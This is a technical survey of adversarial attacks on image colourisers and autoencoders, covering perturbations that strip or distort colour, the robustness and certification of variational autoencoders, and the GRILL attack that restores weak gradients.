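A perturbation that ruins a colouriser's output can also protect a picture from being coloured. In *Uncolorable Examples*, Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2025) cite the arrest of a man in Japan for selling AI-colourised copies of *Godzilla*. They propose that publishers add a faint perturbation to grey films and manga before release, so that a colouriser returns a nearly grey picture. In this case the publisher is the attacker, and the pirate runs the network. They tested five colourisers, all newer than those attacked by Balda and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues.

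### Why grey is the target

A publisher could instead try to make the network produce the wrong colours. Nii and colleagues considered this unreliable, because a pirate could still sell a picture with different but plausible colours.

Human ratings support this argument for some objects but not others. Mullery and Whelan (2022), in *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance*, made 65 recoloured versions of each of 20 photographs. They showed people each version next to the original, without saying which was which, and asked how natural the colours looked. About 36% of the scores for recoloured versions were higher than the originals' average score. Viewers were fairly tolerant of changed hues on painted surfaces and textiles, but gave lower scores to medium and large changes to skin and foliage.

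The same ambiguity makes PSNR a poor measure of attacks on colourisers. In Mullery and Whelan's data, the PSNR of the colour channels had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the human scores, and none of the measures they tested had a correlation above 0.57.

Loss of colour is easier to define. Nii and colleagues used the colourfulness score, which Hasler and Süsstrunk (2003), in *Measuring Colourfulness in Natural Images*, fitted to people's ratings of pictures. It starts from two differences at each pixel, red against green and yellow against blue:

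rg = R − G  and  yb = ½(R + G) − B

The score combines their standard deviations σ and their means μ over the whole picture:

C = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 · √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²)

A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so a grey picture scores 0. If every pixel has the brownish colour R = 120, G = 100, B = 80, then rg is 20 and yb is 30 everywhere, the standard deviations are zero, and the score is 0.3 × 36.1 = 10.8. If half the pixels instead have the opposite tint (80, 100, 120), the means cancel and the score is 36.1. Varied colours therefore raise the score much more than a uniform tint does. Redfern's *HSM3*, a software version of the score, lists 15 as slightly colourful, 33 as moderately colourful and 59 as quite colourful.

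An image can have a high colourfulness score and still have the wrong colours. Hasler and Süsstrunk did not account for hue, and Mullery and Whelan found almost no correlation (−0.02) between colourfulness and naturalness. Li, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Language-based Image Colorization*, give examples where a red sky or blue ghosting raises the score. A fall in colourfulness is good evidence that an attack has removed colour, but the score may not fall when an attack makes the colours absurd.

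### Gradient steps, altered copies and an edge mask

The method, called PAChroma, builds on the iterative fast gradient sign method. It also borrows a technique from attacks on classifiers that Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, introduced. Each step works as follows:

1. Make 20 altered copies of the current image. Divide each copy into blocks, for example three by three, and give every block its own random change, such as a shift, a flip, added noise or a lower resolution.
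2. Colour all the copies, and compute how the colourfulness of each result depends on the input pixels.
3. Average the 20 gradients into ḡ and add the result to a running total: g ← μg + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖₁. Here μ is a constant that sets how much weight earlier steps keep.
4. Move each pixel by M · α in the direction that lowers colourfulness according to the sign of g. M is the pixel's value in an edge mask, and α is the step size.
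5. Clip the result to the budget.

The running total, known as momentum, keeps the search from changing direction at every step. Averaging over altered copies favours perturbations that still work after someone resizes or compresses the image, and these may also work on other networks. Balda and colleagues had to displace the clean image randomly to get a usable gradient, but PAChroma can start from the clean image itself because the colourfulness of a normal output is well above its minimum.

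The mask hides the perturbation along edges, where people are less likely to notice it. Nii and colleagues compute it for each pixel by summing the four neighbouring values, subtracting four times the pixel's own value, and taking the absolute value. They then scale the results to lie between 0 and 1. In a flat area the mask is zero, so the pixels there never change. With α = 1.6 levels and 100 steps, a pixel with mask value M can change by at most 160 × M levels, so it can reach the budget of 16 levels only if M is at least 0.1.

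### Colour loss on the attacked model

Nii and colleagues tested three photo colourisers with different designs: DeOldify, a convolutional network; BigColor, which uses a pretrained image generator; and DDColor, a transformer. They used 100 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 16/255, and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table shows the change in colourfulness, with a column for each model that colours the image and a row for each model on which they computed the perturbation.

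| Perturbation computed on | DeOldify | BigColor | DDColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeOldify | −78.4% | −13.6% | −15.0% |
| BigColor | −28.3% | −82.8% | −24.8% |
| DDColor | −19.7% | −18.3% | −79.4% |
| No model (random noise) | −20.9% | −9.5% | +7.2% |

When the publisher knew the model's weights, PAChroma's perturbation cut the picture's colourfulness score by about four fifths, from between 30 and 37 to between 5 and 8, well below "slightly colourful". Random noise lowered the score far less, although its typical size was about 9 levels per pixel, judging by its PSNR, compared with about 6 for PAChroma's perturbation.

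The budget is twice the 8/255 that many attack papers use, which could make the colourisers look more fragile than they are. But a simpler attack in the same paper, which used the edge mask without the altered copies, cut colourfulness by 80.5% on DeOldify, 96.1% on BigColor and 93.3% on DDColor. Its input PSNRs were 43.2, 37.0 and 40.4 dB, which correspond to typical changes of only 1.8, 3.6 and 2.4 levels. In a follow-up, *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026) reran PAChroma with smaller budgets on 40 ImageNet images. It still removed 68% to 73% of the colourfulness at 8/255 and 47% to 64% at 4/255.

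Output PSNRs under the masked attack were between 22.2 and 24.9 dB, so the colour pictures changed by about 15 to 20 levels. The colourisers therefore amplified the perturbation roughly 4 to 8 times. In a rough comparison with other image networks, this is more than the denoiser DnCNN (0.9 to 2.6 times) and less than the super-resolution network EDSR (16 times). An attacker could probably achieve higher amplification in a colouriser, because an attack towards grey can only remove the colour already in the output.

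Nii and colleagues did not attack a classifier or an autoencoder, so their experiment doesn't show whether colourisers are more fragile than either. An autoencoder that didn't amplify the perturbation would keep most of the picture's colour. Comparing colourisers with autoencoders directly would be easy, since the colourfulness score applies to any colour picture, including an autoencoder's reconstruction.

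PSNR alone is a misleading measure of these attacks. On BigColor, PAChroma removed 82.8% of the colourfulness and random noise removed 9.5%, yet the output PSNR was 23.6 dB with PAChroma and 22.8 dB with the noise, which would make the noise the more damaging of the two. The noise adds brightness errors and may change one colour into another, whereas removing the colour leaves the brightness mostly intact. Even an unmasked attack that removed 97.4% of BigColor's colourfulness lowered the PSNR only to 22.5 dB.

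### Other colourisers keep most of their colour

A publisher can't know which colouriser a pirate will use, so the perturbation has to work on models it was not computed on. On such models, colourfulness fell by only 13.6% to 28.3%. On DeOldify, perturbations from the other two models reduced colourfulness about as much as random noise did, although the noise was larger. Their effect was clearer on DDColor, where random noise slightly raised colourfulness.

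Nii and colleagues say the resulting pictures are still poor enough to hinder resale, but they didn't ask viewers. In one of their printed examples, a perturbation from DeOldify lowered the colourfulness score of DDColor's output from 67.2 to 47.1, which is still above the 45 that Redfern lists as averagely colourful.

The altered copies helped less than the paper's comparison suggests. PAChroma transferred better than the masked attack without copies in all six pairings of models. But the plain attack, with neither copies nor mask, transferred better than PAChroma in four of the six, although its perturbation was more visible. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how much they change the image.

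Perturbations for classifiers seem to transfer much better. With the same budget and the same kind of altered copies, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on one classifier, ResNet-18, that fooled seven others 92.1% of the time on average. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, while PAChroma has to push the output in one particular direction. Wang and colleagues also did not restrict their attack with an edge mask.

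### Compression brings some colour back

JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the scores of PAChroma's pictures from 7.4 to 14.1 on DeOldify, from 5.2 to 7.8 on BigColor and from 7.6 to 14.7 on DDColor, but most of the protection survived. The masked attack without altered copies was much less robust, and its score on DeOldify rose from 6.7 to 24.4. Images with random noise scored 24.3 after the same compression, so the attack had lost its advantage over noise.

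Compression may also dull the colours of an unprotected image. Nii and colleagues give no scores for compressed unprotected images, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining colour loss comes from the perturbation.

### Manga leaves less room for a perturbation

For manga, the researchers used five random seeds to draw sets of 30 images from a collection of 4,367 on the website Danbooru. They attacked two specialised colourisers, AnimeColorDeOldify and Manga Colorization V2. When the colourisers' weights were known, PAChroma worked nearly as well as it did on photographs, lowering colourfulness by 75.9% and 70.8% respectively.

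Transfer between the models almost disappeared on manga. Perturbations computed on AnimeColorDeOldify lowered the other model's score by 5.0%, while those computed on the other model raised AnimeColorDeOldify's score by 0.1%. Nii and colleagues suggest that manga's large flat areas leave little room for a perturbation, and that the higher resolution (576 by 576 pixels, against 256 by 256 for the photographs) may also contribute.

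The edge mask must contribute, since it prevents any change in flat areas. Without the mask or the altered copies, a perturbation made using AnimeColorDeOldify cut the other model's score by 23.8%. Random noise alone cut it by 15.0%, so a weakness shared by the two models may explain little of the effect. When an unmasked perturbation made using the other model was tested on AnimeColorDeOldify, the pictures became 19.5% more colourful, compared with 31.3% for random noise.

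### The 2026 return to wrong colours

In their 2026 paper, Nii and colleagues reconsidered the choice of grey. With a small perturbation budget, or after compression, PAChroma often left faint but correct colours, such as a bluish sky, so the picture still looked natural. Their new method instead pushes the output towards colours that don't suit the content.

To do this they needed a definition of "wrong" that allows for several right answers. They used other networks to label and outline the contents of ImageNet photographs, and for each of 3,032 labels they fitted a distribution to the colours that occur. The new score, CaCDD, averages the following quantity over the labelled pixels of a picture:

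log(1 + D) + H

D is the squared distance between the pixel's colour and the usual colours for that label, measured relative to their spread. H runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the angle between the pixel's hue and the nearest typical hue, with less weight on nearly grey pixels. If cars are often red or blue, a car of either colour scores low, while a purple lawn scores high.

The average CaCDD of unattacked outputs was between 1.25 and 1.41. At a budget of 8/255, the new attack raised it to between 2.29 and 2.83 and increased colourfulness by 72% to 99%. PAChroma lowered CaCDD at the same budget, so by this measure its greyish pictures were more plausible than the unattacked ones.

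Together, the two attacks show that, with known weights, a perturbation of 8 levels can push these colourisers' output towards either grey or stronger colour. PAChroma might have worked just by making the networks less certain, since uncertain colourisers tend towards grey. That can't explain the 2026 attack, which nearly doubled the colourfulness of the output from two of the same three networks.

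It is less certain how bad the new colours look to people, because the researchers judge the attack by the same score it maximises and leave human ratings to future work. Mullery and Whelan's results suggest that wrong hues would spoil a face or a landscape more than a street of painted shops.

Transfer remained weak even at a budget of 32/255. Perturbations computed on BigColor raised CaCDD to 3.05 on BigColor itself, but only to 1.62 on DeOldify and 1.50 on DDColor. The researchers report that computing a perturbation on two models at once improves transfer, but the gain was small and inconsistent. Adding DeOldify to BigColor raised CaCDD on DDColor from 1.50 to 1.57, while adding DDColor to BigColor lowered it on DeOldify from 1.62 to 1.59.

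Neither paper tested colourisers built on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, 31 volunteers chose the results of most diffusion-based colourisers more often than those of DeOldify, BigColor or DDColor. Many diffusion-based colourisers also accept a written description of the colours. Nii and colleagues list protection against such guided colourisation as an open problem.

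## How encoder noise and smoothness protect variational autoencoders

Research on colourisers has concentrated on attacking them, but for variational autoencoders (VAEs), several groups have also studied why attacks fail and how to make them fail more often. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues thought VAEs resisted attacks slightly better than deterministic autoencoders. The obvious difference between the two is that a VAE samples its code at random. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues worked out how this randomness could help in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2021).

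### When a random output counts as robust

A VAE's output has no natural margin like that of a classifier's label, and it varies even when the input stays the same. Camuto and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance r. A model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½

A perturbation passes the test if the output is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the unattacked output. For a VAE, the unattacked output here means the picture that the decoder produces from the mean code, without random sampling. The margin R(x) is the size below which every perturbation of the image x passes.

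The test does not measure reconstruction quality. A network that returned the same grey square for every image would have an unlimited margin, because its output never changes.

For small perturbations, Camuto and colleagues proved a lower bound on the margin:

R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the entries of the code, and p is the probability that the reconstruction lands within r when there is no attack. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound rises with the noise and falls as the encoder becomes more sensitive to its input. The decoder's Jacobian affects the bound through p, because a decoder that is more sensitive to its code scatters the reconstructions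 of even a clean image, so fewer of them land within r.

### Why the same shift can do less harm

Suppose the code is a single number, and the decoder produces an acceptable picture only when the code is below some boundary. Training has put the boundary two standard deviations above the mean, so 97.7% of the codes sampled for a clean image give acceptable pictures. Changing the image by a distance of 1 shifts the mean code by 0.5.

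If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the boundary is 0.2 above the mean, and an attack that shifts the mean by 0.3 leaves 16% of draws on the good side. If the standard deviation is 1, the boundary is 2 above the mean, and the same shift leaves 96% of draws on the good side. The margins are 0.1 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the narrow noise and 1 × 2 / 0.5 = 4 for the wide noise.

This protection depends on a decoder that has learned to tolerate a wide spread of codes. Suppose the first VAE's noise were increased from 0.1 to 1 after training, without changing the decoder. The boundary would still be 0.2 above the mean. Only 58% of clean draws would be good, and a shift of 0.2 would still reduce that to 50%, so the margin would stay at 0.4.

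Willetts and colleagues had described the same mechanism without the formula. An autoencoder with almost no noise can work like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for completely different pictures. If the encoder adds noise during training, the decoder may receive any of several neighbouring codes, so the network does better when they all stand for similar pictures.

### Testing the theory with a maximum-damage attack

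To check the bound, Camuto and colleagues needed an attack without a target image. Their maximum-damage attack searches for the perturbation, within an L2 norm limit, that moves the reconstruction furthest from the clean one. Balda and colleagues had used nearly the same objective on deterministic networks in 2018.

Across five networks and 25 images per dataset, the numerically estimated margins rose almost in line with the theoretical bound. Most of the damage came through the mean of the code and little through its variance, which supports an assumption in the proof. MNIST VAEs were then trained with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation. Those trained with more noise had wider margins and were also better at removing random noise from their inputs.

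Penalising the encoder's Jacobian during training made the VAEs too poor to compare, so the Jacobian's effect was not tested separately. The evidence for the Jacobian's part of the bound comes from the β-VAE, which changes the noise and the Jacobian together.

### Penalties for disentangled codes

A β-VAE multiplies one term of the training loss by a number β, usually above 1. That term keeps the code distributions close to a standard bell curve. The β-VAE's inventors wanted disentangled codes, in which each entry controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. Camuto and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 10 increased the encoder's variance, shrank its Jacobian and widened the margins.

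The penalty also removes information from the code. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained β-VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Raising β from 1 to 10 cut the average divergence between the code distributions and the bell curve from 15.1 to 3.9. This divergence is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the image. A value of 15.1 is enough to tell apart more than three million equally likely images, while 3.9 is enough for only about 50. The β-VAE is therefore robust partly because its code carries less information about the image.

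Willetts and colleagues looked for a penalty that would harm reconstructions less and chose the total correlation, which measures how far the entries of the code depend on one another across the dataset. It is zero if they vary independently. The β-TCVAE puts the extra weight on this quantity alone, and its reconstructions deteriorate more slowly as β rises. The penalties made the VAEs more robust, but the researchers did not attribute this to disentanglement, because the codes did not become noticeably more disentangled.

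In one test, the attacker tried to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into one of the editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looked a lot like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output resembled neither of them, so the attack failed to produce the target image but still spoiled the original.

To recover the lost detail, Willetts and colleagues stacked several layers of codes and applied the penalty only to the top one. In their first version, the decoder read only the bottom layer, and the penalty did not make the model more robust, perhaps because an attacker only had to control that layer. In the final version, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder reads every layer. With four layers and β = 20, its reconstructions of celebrity faces kept fine features that the β-TCVAE lost.

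The researchers also trained classifiers on the VAEs' outputs, which gives a rough measure of how much information survives. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy without and with an attack on the VAE's code. The figures without an attack are the attacked accuracy plus the reported drop.

| What the classifier reads | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN reconstructions | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
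| SVHN codes | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |
| CIFAR-10 codes | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |

The β-TCVAE lowered clean accuracy on house numbers by three points, and the extra layers restored at least that much. On CIFAR-10 they restored none of the lost accuracy, although the hierarchical model was still the most robust. The strongest penalty about doubled the Seatbelt-VAE's resistance, measured by how unlikely the attacked code made the target picture. The attacker's own loss grew by a factor of about ten million, but that loss compares codes, whose scale differs from model to model, so it is weak evidence about the pictures.

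### Guarantees from a limit on amplification

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) wanted a guarantee against any attack up to a set size. They limited each network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. They gave each layer a weight matrix that does not stretch distances, followed by a fixed multiplier. Together, the multipliers give the chosen constant.

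If the decoder's constant is a, the encoder's is b, and the noise has fixed standard deviations σ, the VAE stays within r with probability above q for every perturbation smaller than

√( (1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

The experiments used r = 8 and q = 0.5 on MNIST. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the guaranteed margin falls from 0.22 to 0.05 when both constants increase from 5 to 10.

These are weak guarantees. A perturbation of 0.22 spread over 784 pixels is less than 0.01 per pixel, while an output change of 8 is almost 0.3 per pixel. Two networks with constants of 5 may together stretch a distance 25 times, while the ideal linear autoencoder in the projection argument can't stretch it at all. Barrett and colleagues also estimated margins by attacking the networks, and these were larger than the guarantees and, on average, larger than an ordinary VAE's. Constants below about 5 harmed the reconstructions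 too much, and networks with constants above about 10 were no more robust than ordinary VAEs.

Noise shrinks the margin in this formula but enlarges it in the bound of Camuto and colleagues. The two results agree once we account for training. Barrett and colleagues fix the networks' sensitivity in advance, so noise can only scatter the reconstructions, as in the example of widening the noise after training. In their experiments, the amount of noise mattered little compared with the Lipschitz constants. Noise seems to help mainly by making the networks smoother during training, and a designer who imposes smoothness directly gains little from adding more noise.

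Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, had already trained a VAE with a guarantee of a different kind, a floor under the likelihood that the model assigns to an attacked image. The guarantees have since become much tighter. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, compute a certified worst-case error as follows:

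1. Pass the whole box of permitted inputs through the encoder, layer by layer, to get a range for every mean and standard deviation.
2. Find a box of codes that contains at least 95% of the draws from every distribution in that range.
3. Pass this second box through the decoder and compute the largest possible reconstruction error.

Their method, CIVET, trains the VAE to make this worst case small. The table gives mean squared errors for L∞ budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training used PGD.

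| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: attacked | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 | 0.0043 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
| CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

The first row is evidence against the idea that autoencoders are naturally robust. If the errors are relative to the clean image, the maximum-damage attack moved the ordinary VAE's output at least 2.5 times as far as its input on MNIST and 7 times as far on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is in the range of the colourisers that Nii and colleagues attacked. The encoder's noise was present on both datasets and did not prevent this amplification.

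Adversarial training cut the error under attack more than eightfold on both datasets and barely changed the clean error. CIVET has the advantage of providing a guarantee, but it raised the clean error on CIFAR-10 by half and took 296 minutes to train, compared with 68 for adversarial training.

### Training the encoder between the data points

In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) argue that adversarial training helps so much because ordinary training leaves part of the encoder's behaviour unconstrained. In their toy VAE with a finite list of possible inputs, the encoder kept its random starting values for every input missing from the data. The decoder still became smooth, because the encoder's noise trained it on neighbouring codes.

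During training, their remedy uses a PGD attack to find, for each image, the nearby image whose code distribution is furthest from the original's. The loss then penalises the distance between the two distributions. Choosing the nearby image at random instead helped only a little.

They tested the codes on 17 attributes of celebrity faces, such as "bald" or "smiling". For each attribute they trained a linear classifier on the frozen codes and attacked the photographs with PGD, using 100 steps and 10 restarts. With an ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack was 0.0% for all 17 attributes. With the smooth encoder it ranged from 0.6% for lipstick to 86.5% for baldness, and was close to zero for gender and smiling. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.6 points. Accuracy under attack was highest for attributes that few celebrities have, where the classifier mostly predicts "no" and an attacker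 may need a large change to make it predict "yes".

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from the same group that needs no attacks during training. When many VAEs encode an image generated by their own decoder, they don't recover the code it came from. Training the encoder and decoder to correct this also made the codes less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

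### Attacks that got through

Kuzina and colleagues doubted that β-VAEs and deep hierarchies were as safe as these results suggested. In their targeted attacks on β-VAEs, a higher β kept the attacked image's code closer to the original's. The attacked image still looked like the original, but its reconstruction was more similar to the target's reconstruction than to the original's. Comparing only the codes would not have revealed this.

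They also attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE that produced some of the best images of its time, using 15 celebrity faces with three targets each. They matched only the top few layers of codes to the target's, because they assumed the lower layers carry detail. They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. When they matched the top two layers, the attacked photograph scored 0.97 against the original, so the two were hard to tell apart. Its reconstruction scored 0.25 against the original's reconstruction and 0.65 against the target's, and took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction.

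This is consistent with the results for the Seatbelt-VAE, because nobody had trained NVAE with a total correlation penalty, and Willetts and colleagues had found that stacking layers without the penalty gave no protection. The NVAE result rules out depth as the source of the robustness.

### Most of the protection would suit a classifier too

In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) attacked most of these models under the same protocol. The table shows the similarity (MS-SSIM) between the clean and attacked reconstructions of MNIST digits under a maximum-damage attack, so higher is better.

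| Model | L2 budget 1 | L2 budget 3 | L2 budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| β-VAE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Deterministic, without attacked images | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Deterministic, trained on attacked images | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

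The penalties and Lipschitz limits helped, but training that directly reshapes the encoder helped more. The best model's encoder has no randomness. Its training arranges the codes in several separate clusters and pulls the codes of attacked images towards those of the originals. This training did add noise to the codes, so the result shows only that a network can do without noise once training is over. The paper reporting this result also introduced the model, and it lists untested future attacks as a risk.

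Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, compared matched pairs of random and deterministic autoencoders, but altered the code instead of the image, as an attacker might after intercepting it between sender and receiver. The deterministic versions scored 11% to 14% higher on MNIST and higher by about 1% or less on CelebA. Strong total correlation penalties made the decoder easier to attack in this way. So noise and disentangling penalties can protect against altered images without protecting against altered codes.

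Hardly any of this protection depends on reproducing the input. Researchers had limited the Lipschitz constants of classifiers before Barrett and colleagues did so for VAEs, and adversarial training also comes from work on classifiers. Camuto and colleagues took part of their proof from a method that protects classifiers with random noise. A fair comparison between an autoencoder and a classifier would therefore give both the same noise and training.

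The autoencoder's task itself gives less protection. Copying an image doesn't require amplification, but the sevenfold amplification on CIFAR-10 shows that this does little to limit an ordinary VAE away from its training images.

### A defence that needs the decoder

Unlike an ordinary classifier, an autoencoder has a decoder that can check the code against the image. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak used this in a defence in 2022. An attacked picture of a 7 still looks like a 7, even if the encoder gives it the code of a 3. Decoding that code produces a picture that doesn't match the input, and the mismatch shows which way to move the code.

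The defence assigns every possible code z a height,

U(z) = −log p(x | z) − log p(z)

The first term is large when the decoded picture differs from the input x, and the second is large when the code is an unusual one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution, then moves the code as if it were a ball rolling over this landscape:

1. Start at the code that the encoder outputs, and give it a random push.
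2. Follow its motion for a number of small steps, using the gradient of U to find the slope.
3. Accept the new position, or with some probability return to the old one if errors in the simulation have raised the total energy.
4. Repeat with a new push, and finally decode the code that results.

Suppose the image and the code are single numbers, the decoder returns its code unchanged, and images typically differ from the decoder's output by 0.5. The attacked image is 0.1, but the encoder outputs a code of 3. At that code, the height is 2.9² / 0.5 + 3² / 2, or about 21.3. The height is almost zero at a code of 0.08, so the ball rolls back towards the code that fits the image.

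The defence needs no retraining, but it slows every reconstruction because each step requires a gradient through the decoder. It relies on the decoder being smoother than the encoder, which Cemgil and colleagues found it to be, and on the steps not getting stuck in a local minimum. An attacker who knows about the extra steps can look for a perturbation that survives them.

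## Stronger attacks on autoencoders and what they revealed

Most robustness scores for VAEs come from gradient-based attacks. If the gradient is too weak or points the wrong way, the attack misses harmful perturbations and the network looks safer than it is. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Chethan Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, revised 2026) argues that this happened with several autoencoders. Its attack, GRILL, did up to 57% more damage to NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE, than earlier attacks did, but added little or nothing on two of the other networks.

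### How a weak gradient can hide a harmful direction

The condition number of a matrix compares its strongest and weakest effects on an input:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

Here σ_max is the largest singular value and σ_min is the smallest nonzero one. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.1 has a condition number κ of 100. If a matrix maps some input directions to zero, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues set κ to infinity. They call a matrix ill-conditioned when κ is much larger than 1.

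By this definition, every encoder that compresses its input is ill-conditioned, because the code has fewer entries than the image. That alone doesn't make it fragile. The ideal linear autoencoder has an infinite condition number, but it can't amplify a perturbation because its singular values are all 1 or 0. Training can worsen the conditioning by making some of a layer's singular values very large and others nearly zero.

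Backpropagation computes the gradient of the output distance by multiplying the change in the output by each layer's transposed Jacobian, from the last layer to the first. If each of eight layers shrinks the signal in some direction to a tenth of its size, that signal is 100 million times weaker when it reaches the input.

In a small example network with two inputs, a and b, the encoder doubles both, and the decoder multiplies the first code entry by 5 and the second by 0.001. The whole network therefore multiplies a by 10 and b by 0.002, and its condition number is 5,000. If the attack starts with both inputs displaced by 0.01, the gradient of the squared output distance is 2 × 10² × 0.01 = 2 for a, and 2 × 0.002² × 0.01 = 0.00000008 for b. A step along this gradient changes a and leaves b almost unchanged. That is the right choice, since changing a by 0.1 moves the output by 1, while changing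 b by the same amount moves it by only 0.0002.

In a linear network, small singular values do not hide harmful directions from an attack, because the directions with weak gradients are also the harmless ones. A non-linear decoder can hide them. Suppose it multiplies the second code entry by 0.001 until that entry has moved by 0.1, and multiplies any further movement by 100. Changing b by 0.1 then moves its code entry by 0.2 and the output by about 10, which is ten times the damage that changing a can do. The gradient at the start does not reflect this. An attack on the code would still find the harmful change, because the encoder treats the two inputs alike and the gradient of the squared code distance is 0.08 for each.

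The size of the gradient matters less than its direction. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and Adam, the optimiser that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used, largely cancels differences in scale. In the example, either method would still move b, because b has its own input. But in a real network each pixel contributes to many directions, and the strong ones determine the sign of its gradient.

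### Multiplying the damage at the output by the damage inside

The paper starts from the untargeted versions of the output and latent attacks, which maximise how far the reconstruction or the code moves from its clean value. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first combine them by multiplying the two distances:

L = D_code · D_out

By the product rule, the gradient is

∇L = D_code · ∇D_out + D_out · ∇D_code

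Suppose D_code is 3, D_out is 0.5, and the decoder has reduced the output gradient to zero. The first term is then 3 × 0 = 0. If the code gradient for some pixel is 2, the second term is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the attacker still knows which way to move that pixel.

This version works only if the encoder passes gradients back well. To cover ill-conditioned layers anywhere in the network, GRILL treats every intermediate layer as if it were the code. For a network with n layers, it maximises

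L = D_out · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁)

where D_k is the distance between the attacked and clean values after layer k. The gradient becomes

∇L = (Σ D_k) · ∇D_out + D_out · Σ ∇D_k

The gradient of D₁ passes back through one layer and that of D₂ through two, so a bad layer late in the network can't weaken them. The attack runs as follows:

1. Pass the clean image through the network and store the values after every layer.
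2. Do the same with a slightly altered image, since the gradient at the clean image is zero, and compute all the distances.
3. Multiply the output distance by the sum of the others, and compute the gradient of the result with respect to the pixels.
4. Take a step that increases the product, project the perturbation back into the budget, and repeat from step 2 with the new image.

The product rule doesn't fully explain why multiplying distances should work better than adding them. A sum of distances would also keep a usable gradient after the output gradient vanished. If ∇D_out were exactly zero, GRILL would move in the same direction as an attack on the sum of the layer distances, because D_out would only scale the gradient.

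The two methods differ when the output gradient is weak but not zero. Suppose the layer distances add up to 1,000 and the output distance is 10. A step that raises the output distance by 1 and lowers the layer total by 50 reduces the sum from 1,010 to 961, so an attack that maximises the sum would reject it. The same step raises the product from 10,000 to 10,450. The product depends on relative changes, so a small distance at the output still counts when the distances inside the network are large.

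### NVAE had the most hidden damage

The researchers tested five autoencoders on 2,000 samples: β-VAE, β-TCVAE, NVAE, DiffAE (which has a diffusion model as its decoder) and a masked autoencoder (which learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture). Their main test used universal perturbations with an L∞ budget. They ran each attack with several distance measures, including the L2 distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.

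On NVAE, GRILL caused 38% to 57% more distortion than the earlier attacks, and on DiffAE it caused 14% to 16% more. It caused little or no extra distortion on the β-VAE and the masked autoencoder.

An earlier version of the paper gives the distances themselves for four of the networks. The table shows the average L2 distortion caused by the best earlier attack and by the best form of GRILL.

| Network | L∞ budget | Best earlier attack | GRILL |
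|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.05 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.05 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.07 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| NVAE | 0.035 | 5.7 | 18.7 |
| NVAE | 0.04 | 6.0 | 50.8 |
| NVAE | 0.05 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
| DiffAE | 0.31 | 87.4 | 96.5 |
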